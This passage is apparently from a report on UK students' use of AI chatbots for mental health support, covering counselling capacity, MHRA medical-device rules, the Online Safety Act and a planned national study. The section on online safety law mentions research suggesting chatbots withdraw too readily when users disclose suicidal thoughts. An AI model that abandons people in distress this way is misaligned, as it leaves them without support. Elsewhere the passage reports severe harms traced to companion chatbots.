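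Counselling is expensive, though the cost depends on how many students would use it. A full-time counsellor who gave 20 sessions a week for 40 weeks a year could see about 133 students for six sessions each. Bath would need one or two more counsellors to see the 174 or so respondents who used AI as a therapist or coach. If the same share of all the students invited to take the survey used AI this way, Bath would need about 14 more.

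Many of those students wouldn't come. Extra appointments would help students who use ChatGPT because the waiting list is long, but not those who fear being judged by a counsellor. A buddy scheme or a reason to spend an evening with other people might work better for them, and would cost much less. The Canadian trial in which students texted each other suggests that contact doesn't have to be professional to reduce loneliness.

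Universities can combine these responses. They can issue guidance and ask about AI use at a first appointment without waiting for better evidence, because both are cheap and carry little risk. A vetted chatbot carries more risk, so a university that wants one should first try it with some students and compare them with others offered something else.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, which can include software. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, mental health software is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and "high functionality", meaning it does more than store information, pass it on or show fixed content.

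Using AI to process what someone types counts as high functionality, so a modern chatbot passes that test and its classification depends on its purpose. A chatbot has a medical purpose if its maker intends it to do a clinical task, such as monitoring or treatment, for a condition or clinically significant symptoms. The MHRA gives "AI therapist" as an example of treatment.

| Type of product | Medical purpose? | High functionality? | Medical device? |
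|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pages of advice for people with depression | Yes | No | No |
| AI chatbot sold only for mild sleep problems | No | Yes | No |
| AI chatbot sold as a therapist for depression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot with no medical claims | No | Yes | Usually not |

The maker of a device has to show that it meets safety rules and keep checking for problems once people are using it. Makers can certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, but devices in higher risk classes need approval from an outside body.

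A company cannot avoid these rules just by calling its product a wellbeing app. In one of the MHRA's examples, a company does this, but family doctors and other primary care staff regularly recommend the app to people with moderate depression. The MHRA would infer a medical purpose, and the company would have to meet the rules for devices or stop that use. If university counsellors recommended a wellbeing chatbot to depressed students, its maker could face a similar problem, although the example does not mention universities.

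General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside medical device rules because their makers don't present them as treatment. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) states that such models are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers make no medical claims. In March 2026, the health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed that ChatGPT and Gemini are not regulated as medical technologies, according to *Mental Health Services* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

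The MHRA accepts that regulators can check a product's purpose by looking at how people use it, which might one day matter for a chatbot that very large numbers of people treat as a therapist. For now, the rules are strictest for companies that say they want to help people with depression. A company that makes no such claim can avoid those rules, even if more people with depression use its product.

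The known cases of serious harm do not fit this division well. POST's *AI and mental healthcare* (2025), from Parliament's science and technology office, found that all the severe cases it identified came from general companion chatbots that people used for mental health, a use their makers had not intended. Those products may have more users, but the finding suggests that rules covering only purpose-built products would miss many of the worst cases.

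In *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health*, BACP calls for rules that separate AI used in clinical care from tools that the public uses outside it, arguing that professionals otherwise can't tell which are safe or regulated. In its survey of therapists, 28 per cent had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT, though clients have less reason to mention advice that worked.

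In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA proposed that new AI models in healthcare start under close supervision before they get fuller authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to safety information and stronger enforcement powers. The government has not yet decided which proposals to adopt, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a response will follow at a later date. The proposals would do little for a student who confides in ChatGPT unless the government also changed which products count as medical devices.

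### What online safety law covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 was designed mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

ChatGPT can search the web, which may bring at least that feature under the Online Safety Act. MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* reported that Ofcom, which enforces the Act, has called chatbots such as ChatGPT a grey area and said it would treat them case by case. Ofcom's January 2026 investigation of a companion chatbot company was about age checks for pornography, not emotional support, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

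Even full coverage would give most university students limited protection. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that companies must protect all users from illegal content, but only under-18s from legal content that is harmful, such as material promoting eating disorders. If a chatbot wrongly told a 20-year-old student to stop taking an antidepressant, the advice would probably be legal, and the student would be too old for the extra protection. A reply that encouraged suicide would be harder to classify, because encouraging suicide is a crime when a person does it.

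In February 2026 the government announced it would close the gap for chatbots. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) traces the plan to a scandal over Grok, which people had used to make sexual images of others without consent. The change would make chatbot companies follow the Act's rules on illegal content, according to Tech Newsday's *The U.K. targets AI chatbots in online safety crackdown* (2026). It would clear up the grey area, but poor advice to adults would mostly remain legal. In October, Woodhouse still described the Act as applying to search services and services where users share content, and noted calls to strengthen it on AI.

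One proposal in Parliament addressed mental health more directly. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Scriven asked whether the government could require general-purpose chatbots to make a "hard stop" in some conversations and direct the user to UK mental health services (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A clear referral would help students who don't know whom to ring. But some research suggests that chatbots already withdraw too readily when people disclose suicidal thoughts, and a compulsory stop could make that worse. A rule that required the referral but let the conversation continue would avoid this.

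### The national study

The Bath researchers are now extending their work to several universities. In its announcement, the university said the extended study would look at how students across the UK use AI for mental health support, the possible benefits and risks, and what this means for student support services. It did not say how many universities would take part or when results would appear.

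The number of universities surveyed matters as much as the number of students. Suppose the share of students using AI for support varies between universities with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With ten randomly chosen universities, the national estimate would have a margin of error of about three points, however many students answered at each one. With 40 universities, the margin would fall to about one and a half points. Low response rates would add to the uncertainty.

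A single round of questions would not be enough to measure benefits and risks. But the researchers could learn more from it about support services, because universities differ in how long students wait for counselling and in what they tell students about AI. If some universities publish guidance like Bath's partway through the study, the researchers could test fairly cheaply whether it works by comparing students' use of AI there before and after with use at universities that have not yet published any.
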